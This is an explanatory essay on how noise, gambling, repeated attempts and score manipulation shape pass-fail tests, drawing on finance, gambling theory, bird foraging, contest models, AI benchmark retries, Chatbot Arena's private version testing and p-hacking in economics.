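Roy therefore advised choosing the asset with the largest (μ − T)/σ. This is the margin-to-noise ratio z, with average return in place of true quality. It is now called the Sharpe ratio, after William Sharpe, who described it in 1966. Chebyshev's limit is loose. At z = 2 it allows a 25% chance of disaster, while a bell curve gives 2.3%. But if returns follow a bell curve, the asset with the highest ratio also has the lowest chance of disaster.

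Roy's rule is to choose the asset with the highest value of the average return minus the disastrous level, divided by the standard deviation. Between two assets with equal averages, this ratio favours the less volatile one when the average is above the disastrous level and the more volatile one when it is below. Pav notes this preference for volatility as a defect of the Sharpe ratio as a general measure of investments, but the more volatile asset is the right choice for someone who cares only about clearing the level.

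Roy's original rule also required the investor's expected final wealth to be at least the disaster level. Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) show in *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* that without this requirement, the problem can become one of reaching a target, which the investor solves by borrowing heavily to trade.

Pav suggests that a fund manager might behave this way if clients seem likely to withdraw their money unless the fund beats a benchmark over the next month, though he has no proof that any investor does. A rule that counts only whether a return clears the threshold also ignores the size of the losses. A manager who will lose the clients after a small shortfall has no further reason to avoid a large one.

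### Bold play

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who must reach a fixed target and can bet any part of the money in hand. Each bet doubles the stake or loses it. They proved that if the chance of winning each bet is below one half, the gambler can do no better than "bold play", always betting everything or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less.

Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* compares bold play with "timid play", a series of small, constant bets. Consider a gambler with $50 who wants $100 and bets on red at American roulette, which wins 18 times in 38. The gambler succeeds 47% of the time by staking the whole $50 at once, 37% of the time with repeated $10 bets, and 0.5% of the time with repeated $1 bets.

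The difference comes from the total amount staked. Every dollar bet on red loses about 5.3 cents on average. The bold gambler stakes $50 once, for an average loss of $2.63. The timid gambler makes about 940 bets before going broke or reaching the target, and loses $49.49 on average. Because each gambler finishes with either $100 or nothing, the chance of success is the average final sum divided by 100.

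If each bet favours the gambler, small bets are best, and the chance of reaching the target approaches 100% as the bets get smaller. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with $50 and plays until reaching the target or going broke succeeds half the time, whatever the size of the bets. *Continuous-Time Red and Black* extends the contrast to a gambler whose fortune changes continuously, with bold play best when the game is unfavourable and timid play best when it is favourable. A long test resembles timid play because it makes a weak candidate take many small chances, which gradually bring the candidate's score closer to their true average.

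The theorem assumes that the gambler can bet any amount. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, reviews what happens when the casino limits the stake. Betting as much as possible is still best if the limit is one third of the target, one quarter, one fifth and so on, but not with some other limits. Suppose the limit is between a quarter and a third of the target, and the gambler has slightly less than half. Losing a maximum bet would leave the gambler at least four wins from the target, while losing a slightly smaller bet can leave the gambler only three wins away. When wins are rare enough, the smaller bet is better. Schweinsberg proves that whenever the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, a smaller first bet is better for at least one starting sum, however slight the casino's edge.

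A candidate that can choose how its scores vary can gain far more than it would from bell-shaped noise, which never gives a candidate below the mark more than a 50% chance of passing. Suppose a candidate of quality 50 could score exactly 60 five times out of six and zero otherwise. Its average would still be 50, but it would pass a mark of 60 with a probability of 83%. If scores can't be negative, no gamble with that average does better, because passing more often would push the average above 50. The highest possible chance for a candidate of quality q below a mark T is therefore q/T. A gambler in a fair game has the same chance, 50/60, of turning $50 into $60.

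This gamble usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, so it has negative skew. Pav finds a similar pattern for averages of many returns. Negative skew raises the chance of clearing a given level if the expected average is within one standard error of it. Beyond that distance, positive skew raises the chance, which favours long shots for candidates far below a mark.

### Hungry birds

The same logic applies to a small bird looking for food. If the bird must eat a certain amount by dusk to survive the night, and two food sources have the same average yield, it should choose the steady one when that average is enough and the variable one when it isn't. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule. Thomas Caraco and colleagues published the first direct test in 1980. They found that yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, avoided risk when they could expect enough food for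 the day and sought it when they couldn't.

In *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, Caraco (1981) describes a later, fuller test with four dark-eyed juncos in 84 experiments. In an aviary kept at 10°C with ten hours of light, a 19-gram junco ate 765 millet seeds a day to maintain its weight. It ate 163 in the first 90 minutes, leaving 602 for the rest of the day. Caraco then withheld food for one to four hours and controlled how fast the bird could eat afterwards. A bird could expect 900 more seeds by evening after a one-hour fast at 120 seeds an hour, but only 270 after a four-hour fast at 60 seeds an hour.

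One feeding station always offered the same number of seeds, for example four. The other offered one of two numbers with equal probability and the same average, for example none or eight. Each experiment began with 24 trials in which only one station had food, so the bird could learn what each offered. In the next 25 trials the bird chose freely, and Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one station as a preference.

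| Expected food | Experiments | Preferred constant | Preferred variable | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than enough | 34 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| About enough | 30 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Too little | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

The reversal is striking, particularly because two of the birds went through all three conditions. However, four birds are a small sample, and the 84 experiments were repeated tests of the same individuals. The birds' choices also barely affected whether they would reach the daily requirement. A hungry bird that expected 270 seeds, at an average of four per choice, had about 67 choices left. If it always took the gamble between none and eight, its total would have a standard deviation of about 33 seeds. Its shortfall was 332 seeds, ten times as large, so the gamble had almost no chance of making up the difference. The birds' preferences changed in the direction the rule predicts,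 but hunger may simply have made them prefer variable food, regardless of the actual odds.

A reviewer of Caraco's paper doubted that the pattern would hold generally in nature, because a bird in a chronically poor habitat might do better by cutting its energy needs. A 1990 experiment gave the rule further support. Yellow-eyed juncos preferred variable food in the cold and constant food when it was warmer, according to *Both the past and the present affect risk-sensitive decisions*, a study of hummingbirds. The hummingbird study also notes that the length of deprivation differs considerably between experiments and may affect the results, because past feeding often influences present choices.

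Later evidence limited the scope of the energy-budget rule. *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules* reports that, across species, animals usually avoid variable amounts of food but almost universally prefer variable delays before it arrives. The rule predicts that both preferences should reverse with the animal's energy supply, but by the late 1990s several attempts to produce that reversal with delays had failed. Meta-analyses also found that the strength of a preference for or against variable amounts depends on the standard deviation relative to the average reward. Energy reserves seem to shift the choice in some experiments, but the day's energy requirement is only one of several influences.

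### When candidates choose their own risk

In a contest, the score needed to win depends on everyone else's performance, so a weak contestant who gambles can displace a strong one. *Less competition, more meritocracy?* (Fang and Noe, 2018) models a contest in which the m best performers out of n win a place. Each contestant is either strong or weak and knows only its own type. A contestant can freely choose any distribution of non-negative performance whose average equals its ability.

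Weak contestants can either "concede", aiming only to beat other weak contestants, or "challenge" the strong by taking larger risks. For example, if the strong have three times the ability of the weak, a weak contestant can copy a strong one's strategy a third of the time and score zero otherwise, which gives it a third of a strong contestant's chance of winning. Weak contestants challenge if this offers a better chance than competing only with one another.

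Let θ be the proportion of strong contestants in the population and R the ratio of strong to weak ability. With a single place, the two chances for a weak contestant are

if the weak concede: (1 − θ)^(n−1)/n

if the weak challenge: 1/(n(θR + 1 − θ))

A weak contestant that concedes can win only if all its rivals are also weak, which becomes less likely as the number of contestants grows. Once weak contestants challenge, the probability that the winner is strong is θR/(θR + 1 − θ), regardless of how many contestants there are.

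Suppose that 30% of contestants are strong and R is 3. With two contestants, the weak concede and the winner is strong 51% of the time. With three or more, the weak challenge and the figure is 56%, even with a thousand contestants. If strong contestants always beat weak ones, the figure would be 97% with ten contestants. Adding contestants beyond three therefore doesn't help the organiser, and Fang and Noe show that it can do harm if the added contestants are weaker on average than the original ones.

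Offering more places can help an organiser who wants strong winners. In Fang and Noe's example with ten contestants, the organiser gains one point for each strong winner and loses one for each weak winner. The best number of places is three if the strong always beat the weak, but five if contestants choose their own risks. Without gambling, each extra place is more likely than the last to go to a weak contestant. When contestants can gamble, extra places make long shots less attractive to the weak, and the average winner remains 56% likely to be strong with up to five places. With a sixth place, the weak concede and the share of strong winners falls to just under half.

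The opposite adjustment is appropriate when contestants can't control the noise. In an earlier model by the economist Edward Lazear, employers who know that luck affects performance raise the standard for promotion. An organiser therefore needs to know whether contestants chose the variation before deciding whether to tighten or relax the rules.

Fang and Noe's cutoff is relative, so their results on the number of candidates do not apply to a fixed pass mark, where one candidate's gamble does not affect another's chance of passing. Their assumption that candidates can freely choose their gambles can still be used. Suppose weak candidates have an ability of 20, strong candidates have 60, and 30% are strong. Under that assumption, a candidate whose ability q is below the pass mark T passes with probability q/T.

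| Pass mark | Weak candidates passing | Strong candidates passing | Share of passers who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 40 | 50% | 100% | 46% |
| 60 | 33% | 100% | 56% |
| 80 | 25% | 75% | 56% |
| 120 | 17% | 50% | 56% |

Raising the pass mark increases the share of strong candidates among those who pass, until the mark reaches the strong candidates' level of ability. Above that level, strong candidates must also gamble to pass, and raising the mark further only reduces the number who pass.

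Real candidates rarely have such freedom. A student can guess boldly or prepare for only half the syllabus, but can't choose to score exactly 60 five times in six. Fang and Noe find that a ceiling on performance leaves their conclusions about the quality of selection unchanged, as long as the ceiling is no lower than the ability of strong candidates. They cite studies of fund managers and laboratory experiments with professionals as evidence that people take risks strategically in highly competitive settings. Their model predicts that employers worried about such risk-taking will dismiss fewer people than performance alone would justify. In one study they cite, mutual funds replaced only 14% of the managers in the worst-performing tenth. That fits the prediction, though funds may keep poor performers for many other reasons.

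## Repeated attempts and choosing which result counts

Few candidates can shape how their scores vary, but many can simply try again. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of passing, a candidate misses out only by failing every time, so

chance of at least one pass in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a pass mark of 60 and noise of 10, a candidate of quality 50 has a 16% chance of passing a single test. Over five attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 58%.

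| True quality | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 7% | 29% | 75% |
| 50 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| 55 | 31% | 84% | over 99% |
| 60 | 50% | 97% | over 99% |
| 65 | 69% | over 99% | over 99% |

Repeated attempts help a candidate below the pass mark only because the test is noisy. Without noise, the candidate would get the same result every time.

Five tests contain more information than one, but counting only the best score wastes the extra information. In the example population, whose average quality is 50, 19% of candidates pass a single test, and the average quality of those who pass is 53.2. If everyone takes five tests and the best score counts, 57% pass and the average quality of those who pass drops to 52.1. If the examiner averages the same five scores instead, 7% pass and their average quality is 57.2.

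### Noise that stays and noise that changes

The formula assumes that every attempt draws completely new noise. Usually some of the noise stays the same from one attempt to the next:

score on attempt i = q + S + Fᵢ

S is the shared noise, which stays the same across all of a candidate's attempts, and Fᵢ is the fresh noise of attempt i. Retaking the test redraws only F. The next table shows the candidate of quality 50 again. Its total noise is fixed at 10, so its chance of passing on a single attempt is fixed at 16%, but the shared part of the variance varies across the table.

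| Shared part of the noise variance | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| 50% | 16% | 41% | 65% |
| 90% | 16% | 26% | 34% |
| 100% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The best of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is only 1.87 above. If attempts share most of their noise, the part that varies between them has a small standard deviation, so taking the best of even 20 attempts adds little to the score.

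How much noise is shared depends on what changes between attempts. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study had noise of 1.0 point across reruns but about 2.1 points overall. If it retook the test on the same tasks, more than three quarters of the noise variance would stay the same. With new tasks each time, nearly all of the noise would differ between attempts, and retaking the test would help much more.

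### Four attempts at the same problem

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes SRE-Bench, which the team built to test whether AI agents can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Each of its 262 problems has one compiled program and six tasks, and an agent must complete all six tasks to solve the problem. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the problems in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% in a single attempt and 68.7% within four.

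If Sol had a 55.9% chance of success on every attempt at every problem, it would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts (1 − 0.441⁴). The actual figure is 27 points lower because the problems are not equally difficult for it. Sol solves some almost every time and others almost never, so extra attempts rarely change the result on those problems. A problem's difficulty acts like shared noise because it is the same at every attempt.

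*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) illustrates unequal difficulty with two tasks. An agent meets one of them 75% of the time and succeeds on it with probability 0.2. It meets the other 25% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.8, so its average success rate is 35%. Compared with an agent that succeeds 35% of the time on every task, unequal difficulty lowers the chance of at least one success in four attempts at a task from 82% to 69%, but raises the chance of succeeding in all four from 1.5% to 10%.

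Sol's results differ widely between types of program. The last column shows what four independent attempts would achieve if all problems of the same type were equally hard.

| Type of program | Problems | Solved in one attempt | Solved within four | Predicted within four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocols | 64 | 94% | 100% | over 99% |
| File formats | 64 | 94% | 100% | over 99% |
| Malware | 64 | 20% | 48% | 60% |
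| Games | 64 | 13% | 25% | 41% |
| Firmware | 6 | 83% | 83% | over 99% |

Allowing for these five types lowers the overall prediction from 96% to 76%. Most of the remaining gap to 68.7% probably comes from differences within each type. For example, Sol succeeded in 25% of attempts at games written in the programming language C, but in fewer than 2% of attempts at games written in Rust. These runs had no spending limit and no cybersecurity safeguards. Sol did worse under the tighter public settings reported in Vals AI's *SRE Bench*, but the four large types ranked in the same order, from 66% of protocol problems solved to none of the games.

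Astra's results show the same unevenness, although its 99.2% looks close to the 99.98% that equal difficulty would predict.

| Successful attempts out of four | Problems, actual | Problems, if all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 191 | 157 |
| 3 | 33 | 86 |
| 2 | 23 | 18 |
| 1 | 13 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |

Astra can get three different scores from the same 1,048 attempts, because it solved 73% of problems on every attempt, 88% on an average attempt and 99% at least once.

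After many attempts, a benchmark score depends mostly on the hardest problems. If a problem has a fixed success rate, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average over a whole benchmark can improve much more slowly, following a power law, if enough problems have success rates near zero. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Four attempts then solve 80% of problems, compared with 94% if every problem had a success rate of one half. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends spending extra test runs on the hardest problems, since the score after many attempts is almost the same whether an easier problem has a success rate of 25% or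 75%.

### Testing many versions and submitting the best

A developer can also get more attempts by entering several versions of a product and keeping the one with the highest score. The best-known dispute over this practice concerns the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into a score for each model.

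In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers privately tested many unnamed versions and published a score only for the one they chose. The researchers sampled 5,864 match-ups between January and March 2025, asked the models who had made them, and traced 27 private versions to Meta and 10 to Google. Including versions on a separate leaderboard for image tasks, Meta had 43. According to the paper's conference version, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

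Singh and colleagues prove that the best of two or more equally good entries has a higher expected score than a single entry whenever the scores contain any noise. To test this in practice, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

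Arena replied that the error ranges of the identical copies overlap, so their scores don't show a real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who enters two copies and publishes the higher score benefits from the chance difference between them.

The more important disagreement is about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how widely the versions' scores vary. In its own simulation, based on real votes, testing 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes produced a gain of about 11 points.

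The best of 50 draws is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies noise with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The identical copies had error ranges of about ±21 points. If those are the usual 95% ranges, the standard deviation was nearer 11 points, and the best of 50 such copies would gain about 24. Arena's figure is therefore plausible for models with many votes but too low for models with few. In both calculations, the gain from luck alone is far below 100 points.

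In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators also object that the simulation doesn't distinguish between versions that score highest by luck and versions that really are better. They say that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's purpose. The formula for the average lead of those who pass can separate luck from real differences. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise is 5, which gives a reliability of 0.8. The highest-scoring of 27 versions would then lead the average version by about 22 points, of which 18 would be real and 4 would be luck.

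The real part of a score gain helps users only if they get the version that earned the score. In April 2025 the leaderboard's operators said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model it entered was customised to appeal to human voters. They then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew about the option. Under Arena's published policy in force in April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, all developers may test several versions before release. If a model was tested anonymously beforehand, its score remains "preliminary" until it receives enough new votes after release.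 New votes work like a retest, because the luck that helped a version win does not carry over to them. But if the old votes still count, the new ones only dilute the bias. Adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce a gain of 11 points to about 7. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every private score instead.

Choosing the best result can also be harmless. OpenAI states that the scores in its Astra announcement are the highest achieved at any "effort", a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. On SRE-Bench, Spence and colleagues found that Astra's single-attempt success rate rose from 52% at the lowest effort to 88% at the highest, so luck contributes very little to the maximum. By contrast, if five settings were equally good, reporting the best score would raise the expected result by 1.16 standard deviations of the noise.

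### Reporting only the favourable analysis

Scientific studies also face a pass mark. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. With bell-shaped noise, the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A study of an effect that doesn't exist passes 5% of the time, but if the researcher runs 20 independent analyses, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Analyses of the same data share much of their noise, so the chance rises less in practice. But a researcher who can vary the outcome, the period and the control variables still has many attempts. Trying many analyses and reporting the ones that pass is known as p-hacking, after the p-value, the probability that researchers compare with the 5% cutoff.

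In *Star Wars* (2016), Brodeur, Lé and colleagues examined 50,000 tests published in three leading economics journals. They found too few p-values between 0.25 and 0.10 and too many just below 0.05. The excess made up 10 to 20% of the barely significant results. They concluded that journals' preference for significant results couldn't fully explain the pattern and that researchers were choosing analyses that passed.

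Journals can create a sudden jump in the number of published results at the cutoff without any p-hacking. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) simulates one scenario in which a journal publishes every significant result but only one in ten of the others. Published results would then be far more common just past the cutoff than just short of it, even if every author reported a single planned analysis.

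Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, addressed this problem by looking at papers as first submitted to a journal. The clustering was already there, so the journal's selection could not be the only cause. Editors were more likely to reject papers with marginally significant results without sending them to reviewers, while reviewers tended to favour significant results. Overall, peer review changed the distribution little. But authors may also have decided not to submit whole studies that found nothing, which would still be selection by result, though not a choice between analyses of the same data.

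Rounding is another possible cause. If a paper prints an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, their ratio is exactly 2, just past 1.96, but the unrounded ratio could be anything from 1 to 5. *Detecting p-hacking* (2019) reanalysed the data from *Star Wars* with six statistical tests. Four showed evidence of p-hacking in the rounded figures, but only one did in a subsample after a correction for rounding.

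The same correction weakened part of a later finding. In 2020, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes reported more p-hacking in instrumental-variable studies, and to a lesser extent in difference-in-difference studies, than in randomised trials. An instrumental-variable study relies on an outside factor that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause, while a difference-in-difference study compares changes over time between an affected group and an unaffected one. Kranz and Pütz (*Methods Matter*, 2022) corrected for rounding, and the evidence at the 5% cutoff disappeared for difference-in-difference studies but remained for instrumental-variable ones. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes accepted the change in a reply with the same main title, calling the lost result their "shakiest finding" and noting that their other results had held up.

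Some fields show little clustering. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) compared the number of results just on either side of the usual significance cutoffs, in bands of ten different widths, and found at most weak evidence of an excess on the significant side. Some studies in that literature use data from commercial learning platforms with millions of observations, so their estimates have very little noise and the researchers have no need to search for a significant result.

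The evidence for selection is therefore strongest for instrumental-variable studies, and even the original estimate of 10 to 20% applies only to results just past the cutoff. But a lack of clustering doesn't rule out selection. Researchers who stop at the first significant analysis leave an excess of results just past the cutoff, because chance produces narrow passes more often than wide ones. If they run every analysis and report the strongest, the distribution of results shifts more smoothly and may show no visible jump.

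### When a retry is fair

Retrying is legitimate when the user needs only one success and can recognise it. A programmer with a reliable automatic check can ask a model for four solutions and keep one that works. Astra's 99.2% is the relevant score in that setting. But on 69 of the 262 SRE-Bench problems, Astra produced both right and wrong answers, and a private grader identified the right ones. Spence and colleagues did not test whether the model could identify them itself. If a user cannot check the answers and picks one at random, the success rate is 88%.

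A retry is also fair if the candidate has improved since the last attempt, as when a learner driver takes more lessons, because the new test measures a different true quality. Repeating a test that broke down is fair too, if the examiner looks for faults in the test as carefully after a pass as after a fail. Otherwise only candidates who failed get a second chance. A researcher can reasonably try many analyses while exploring the data, as long as they report them all or test the chosen one on new data.

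To interpret a pass, a reader needs to know how many attempts there were and how the reported result was chosen. The count should include unpublished attempts, such as earlier candidate models that failed the same release test. Suppose a candidate's quality is equally likely to be 45 or 65, the pass mark is 60 and the noise is 10. If the candidate passes on its only attempt, the odds are about 10 to 1 that its quality is 65. If it passes at least once in five independent attempts, the odds fall to 3.4 to 1. With 20 attempts they fall to 1.3 to 1, so the pass is almost no evidence of quality. But if the examiner averages the scores from five attempts and the average is above the mark, the odds are about 2,000 to 1.

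## Improving, giving up or altering the score

A candidate that gambles or retries leaves its own quality unchanged. Many candidates can also change their quality, by preparing harder or by not bothering to prepare. Bertola (2024), in *Performance in Pass-Fail Assessments*, models that choice. The candidate earns a fixed reward for passing, however high the score, and pays for better performance in effort:

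value of aiming at quality q = R × Φ((q − T)/σ) − cost of reaching q

R is the value of a pass to the candidate. The noise σ here includes the candidate's uncertainty about how well its preparation has worked.

### Fearing failure or hoping for luck

One more point of quality raises the chance of passing by about φ((q − T)/σ)/σ, where φ is the height of the bell curve. This gain is largest at the mark and tiny far above or below it. Each extra point also takes more effort than the one before. The candidate may therefore have two sensible plans, either to prepare enough to be above the mark and risk an unlucky fail, or to prepare little, stay below the mark and hope for a lucky pass. Preparing a moderate amount would take a good deal of effort and still leave a poor chance of passing.

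Suppose a candidate has a quality of 40 without preparation, and the effort of improving by x points offsets (x/30)² of the value of a pass. Improving by 30 points would then offset the full value. The table gives the candidate's best choice at two levels of noise.

| Pass mark | Quality chosen, noise of 5 | Chance of passing | Quality chosen, noise of 15 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
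| 50 | 56.3 | 90% | 51.9 | 55% |
| 55 | 60.3 | 86% | 51.7 | 41% |
| 60 | 64.4 | 81% | 49.3 | 24% |
| 62 | 66.0 | 79% | 47.5 | 17% |
| 63 | 40.0 | almost 0 | 46.6 | 14% |

With noise of 5, raising the mark makes the candidate work harder until the mark reaches 62. At that mark, the burden of the effort equals 75% of the value of a pass, and the chance of passing is 79%, so preparing is only just worthwhile. If the mark rises by one more point, the candidate stops preparing altogether. Raising the noise from 5 to 6 while the mark stays at 62 has the same effect, because a quality of 66 no longer passes often enough to justify the effort.

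With noise of 15, there is no jump. The candidate works hardest when the mark is about 52, which it passes half the time, and its effort declines gradually as the mark rises further.

Bertola draws several lessons for examiners. An examiner who raises the mark must also make the test more accurate, or some candidates will give up. At a fixed mark, a candidate above the mark makes the most effort when the test is accurate enough to give it about an 84% chance of passing, which means it is one standard deviation of the noise above the mark. If the test becomes more accurate still, the candidate can aim closer to the mark because it needs a smaller safety margin. When candidates differ and accuracy is expensive, an examiner who wants the best average performance will usually leave some candidates fearing failure and others hoping to pass by luck.

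The model also implies that an examiner who wants good performance and makes symmetric errors should not fail more than half of the candidates. Leading journals and selective universities reject far more. Bertola suggests that they have limited room, or that they treat a high rejection rate as a sign of quality. Candidates in Bertola's model know how hard the task is. *Advising with Threshold Tests* (Izgarshev and Lukyanov, 2025) presents a later model in which they can infer the difficulty from the pass mark, which also changes their effort.

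### Bertola's exam data

Bertola compares the model with results from an economics exam that Bertola and colleagues gave to university students. The exam had 22 questions with four options each. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost a third of a point, and students needed 12 points to pass. About 47% of them passed.

Two overlapping bell curves fit the scores closely. One is centred at 6.8 points and contains 31.5% of the students, while the other is centred at 13.2 and contains the rest. Both have a standard deviation of a little over 3 points. On those figures, about 64% of the upper group and 5% of the lower group would pass. Bertola interprets this to mean that about a third of the students hoped for luck and two thirds feared failure.

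The scores are consistent with that reading but don't establish it. A single bell curve fits much worse, but with a p-value of 0.08 it would not be rejected at the usual 5% level. The two groups also overlap so much that the fitted curve has only one peak. And two groups could form without anyone choosing between two plans, for example if a third of the students had arrived with a weaker grounding in mathematics. Students could retake the exam, so they lost little by sitting it unprepared. The pass mark and the number of questions stayed the same, so the data can't show whether a small change in either would make anyone give up. An examiner could test that by setting a slightly higher pass mark or a shorter exam for randomly chosen classes and measuring how much they study.

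The data are more informative about noise. Bertola estimates that the limited number of questions accounts for about 44% of the variance in scores within each group. A student at the centre of the upper group is 1.2 points above the pass mark, but the noise from this source is about 2.3 points, so that student would fail about 30% of the time. Lengthening the exam from 22 questions to 33 would reduce the noise in the share of right answers only from about 10 percentage points to 8.

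### Three responses to a target

According to management writers, people under pressure to meet a target can improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. Commoncog, a business website, quotes this list from Donald Wheeler's book *Understanding Variation* and recommends it as a practical version of Goodhart's law. Hunter, in *Distorting the System, Distorting the Data or Improving the System*, credits the list to Brian Joiner's book *Fourth Generation Management*. In a forum comment, shadowsun7, who wrote the Commoncog essay, also attributes it to Joiner, so Joiner is the most likely source. Wheeler and Joiner both developed ideas associated with Deming, who ran the red bead experiment.

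A school can improve the system by teaching better, distort the system by dropping every subject that the test leaves out, or distort the data by changing pupils' answers. Bertola's candidates can also stop trying, which the list omits.

### Manipulation before the test

Drilling old exam questions can add points to a score without adding much knowledge, and so can training an AI model on material that closely resembles a benchmark. Candidates do both before they know their score. If manipulation adds m points, then

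chance of passing = Φ((q + m − T)/σ)

In this formula, a point of manipulation raises the chance of passing by as much as a point of real quality. For a candidate at the mark, either one raises it by 19 percentage points if the noise is 2, by 4 if it is 10 and by 2 if it is 20. For a candidate ten points below the mark, a little noise increases the effect of both equally, because without noise one extra point would still leave them below the mark.

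Noise alone therefore gives a candidate no reason to prefer manipulation to improvement. The choice depends on how much effort each takes. Suppose that effort rises with the square of the points gained, and that manipulation takes half as much effort as improvement for the same number of points. The candidate then does best by gaining two points through manipulation for every point gained through improvement. Noise changes the total number of points but not this ratio.

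Noise can discourage manipulation that has a fixed downside, such as the risk of expulsion. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a candidate of quality 55 could add 10 points to their score by buying the questions in advance. This would raise their chance of passing by 99 percentage points with noise of 2, by 38 with noise of 10, and by 20 with noise of 20. A candidate who would take the risk only for a gain of at least 30 percentage points would cheat on the two more accurate tests but not on the noisiest one.

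A noisy test may still attract more manipulation if whatever makes it noisy also makes cheating easier. A test of 25 questions is noisier than one of 500, and it is also easier to memorise. An examiner who is used to erratic scores may take a suspicious one for luck. Real improvement remains useful on the next test and in the work that follows, while a memorised answer is of little use elsewhere. Unlike improvement or cheating, gambling and repeated attempts help a weak candidate only if scores vary.

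### When strong candidates have no need to manipulate

A pass mark can also reduce manipulation. If a school district pays teachers for every point their pupils score, every teacher can earn more by teaching to the test. If it instead pays a fixed bonus for reaching a moderate mark, only weaker teachers have a reason to do so, because good teachers expect to reach the mark anyway.

This argument holds when the strong candidates' quality is far above the mark relative to the noise. The next table shows how much adding five points by manipulation raises the chance of passing a mark of 60.

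| True quality | Gain with noise of 5 | Gain with noise of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2 percentage points | 8 percentage points |
| 60 | 34 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| 75 | 0.1 percentage points | 7 percentage points |

When the noise is 5, a candidate of quality 75 gains almost nothing by altering its score, so the slightest drawback or scruple is enough to keep it honest. If the noise rises to 20, the same candidate can no longer count on passing and has nearly as much to gain as one at the pass mark. More noise therefore reduces the temptation for borderline candidates and increases it for everyone else.

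An examiner who lowers the mark to a moderate level to keep strong candidates honest may also make them complacent. Manipulation and improvement add equally to the chance of passing, so a candidate with no reason to manipulate has no reason to improve either, unless it values quality for its own sake.

### Manipulation after the score is known

Someone who can alter a score after seeing it has a great advantage over someone who must act beforehand. Suppose that a candidate of quality 55 faces a pass mark of 60 with noise of 10. Adding three points before the test raises its chance of passing from 31% to 42%. Adding up to three points afterwards, only when the score falls between 57 and 60, raises it by the same amount. But a score in that range comes up only 11% of the time, so the candidate needs the alteration in about one test out of nine.

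For a candidate near the pass mark, noise makes preparation a less certain route to a pass. Once the score is known, however, changing a 57 to a 60 turns a certain fail into a certain pass. Noise can therefore make a borderline candidate more likely to alter its results and less likely to prepare, if it has access to them.

The number of passes that such alterations produce depends on how many scores lie just below the mark. In the example population, quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose someone raises every failing score of 57 or more to the pass mark of 60.

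| Noise | Pass without help | Pass because of the lift | Share of passers lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 7% | 67% |
| 10 | 19% | 8% | 30% |
| 20 | 31% | 5% | 15% |

With the usual noise of 10, about 30% of those who pass do so only because of manipulation. That share falls as the noise rises, because a noisier test spreads scores out and more candidates pass unaided. With the noise still at 10, lifting scores by up to three points accounts for 7% of passes when the mark is 40 and 43% when it is 70.

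The manipulated share is a poor measure of the harm done. Lifting every near miss has the same effect as lowering the mark from 60 to 57. With noise of 10, this reduces the passers' average quality only from 53.2 to 52.8, since someone who scored 58 is barely worse than someone who scored 60. On the accurate exam described earlier (quality spread of 10, noise of 5), the distribution of scores is identical, so the manipulated share is again 30%, but the passers' average quality falls by more, from 62.9 to 61.0.

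### The New York Regents exams

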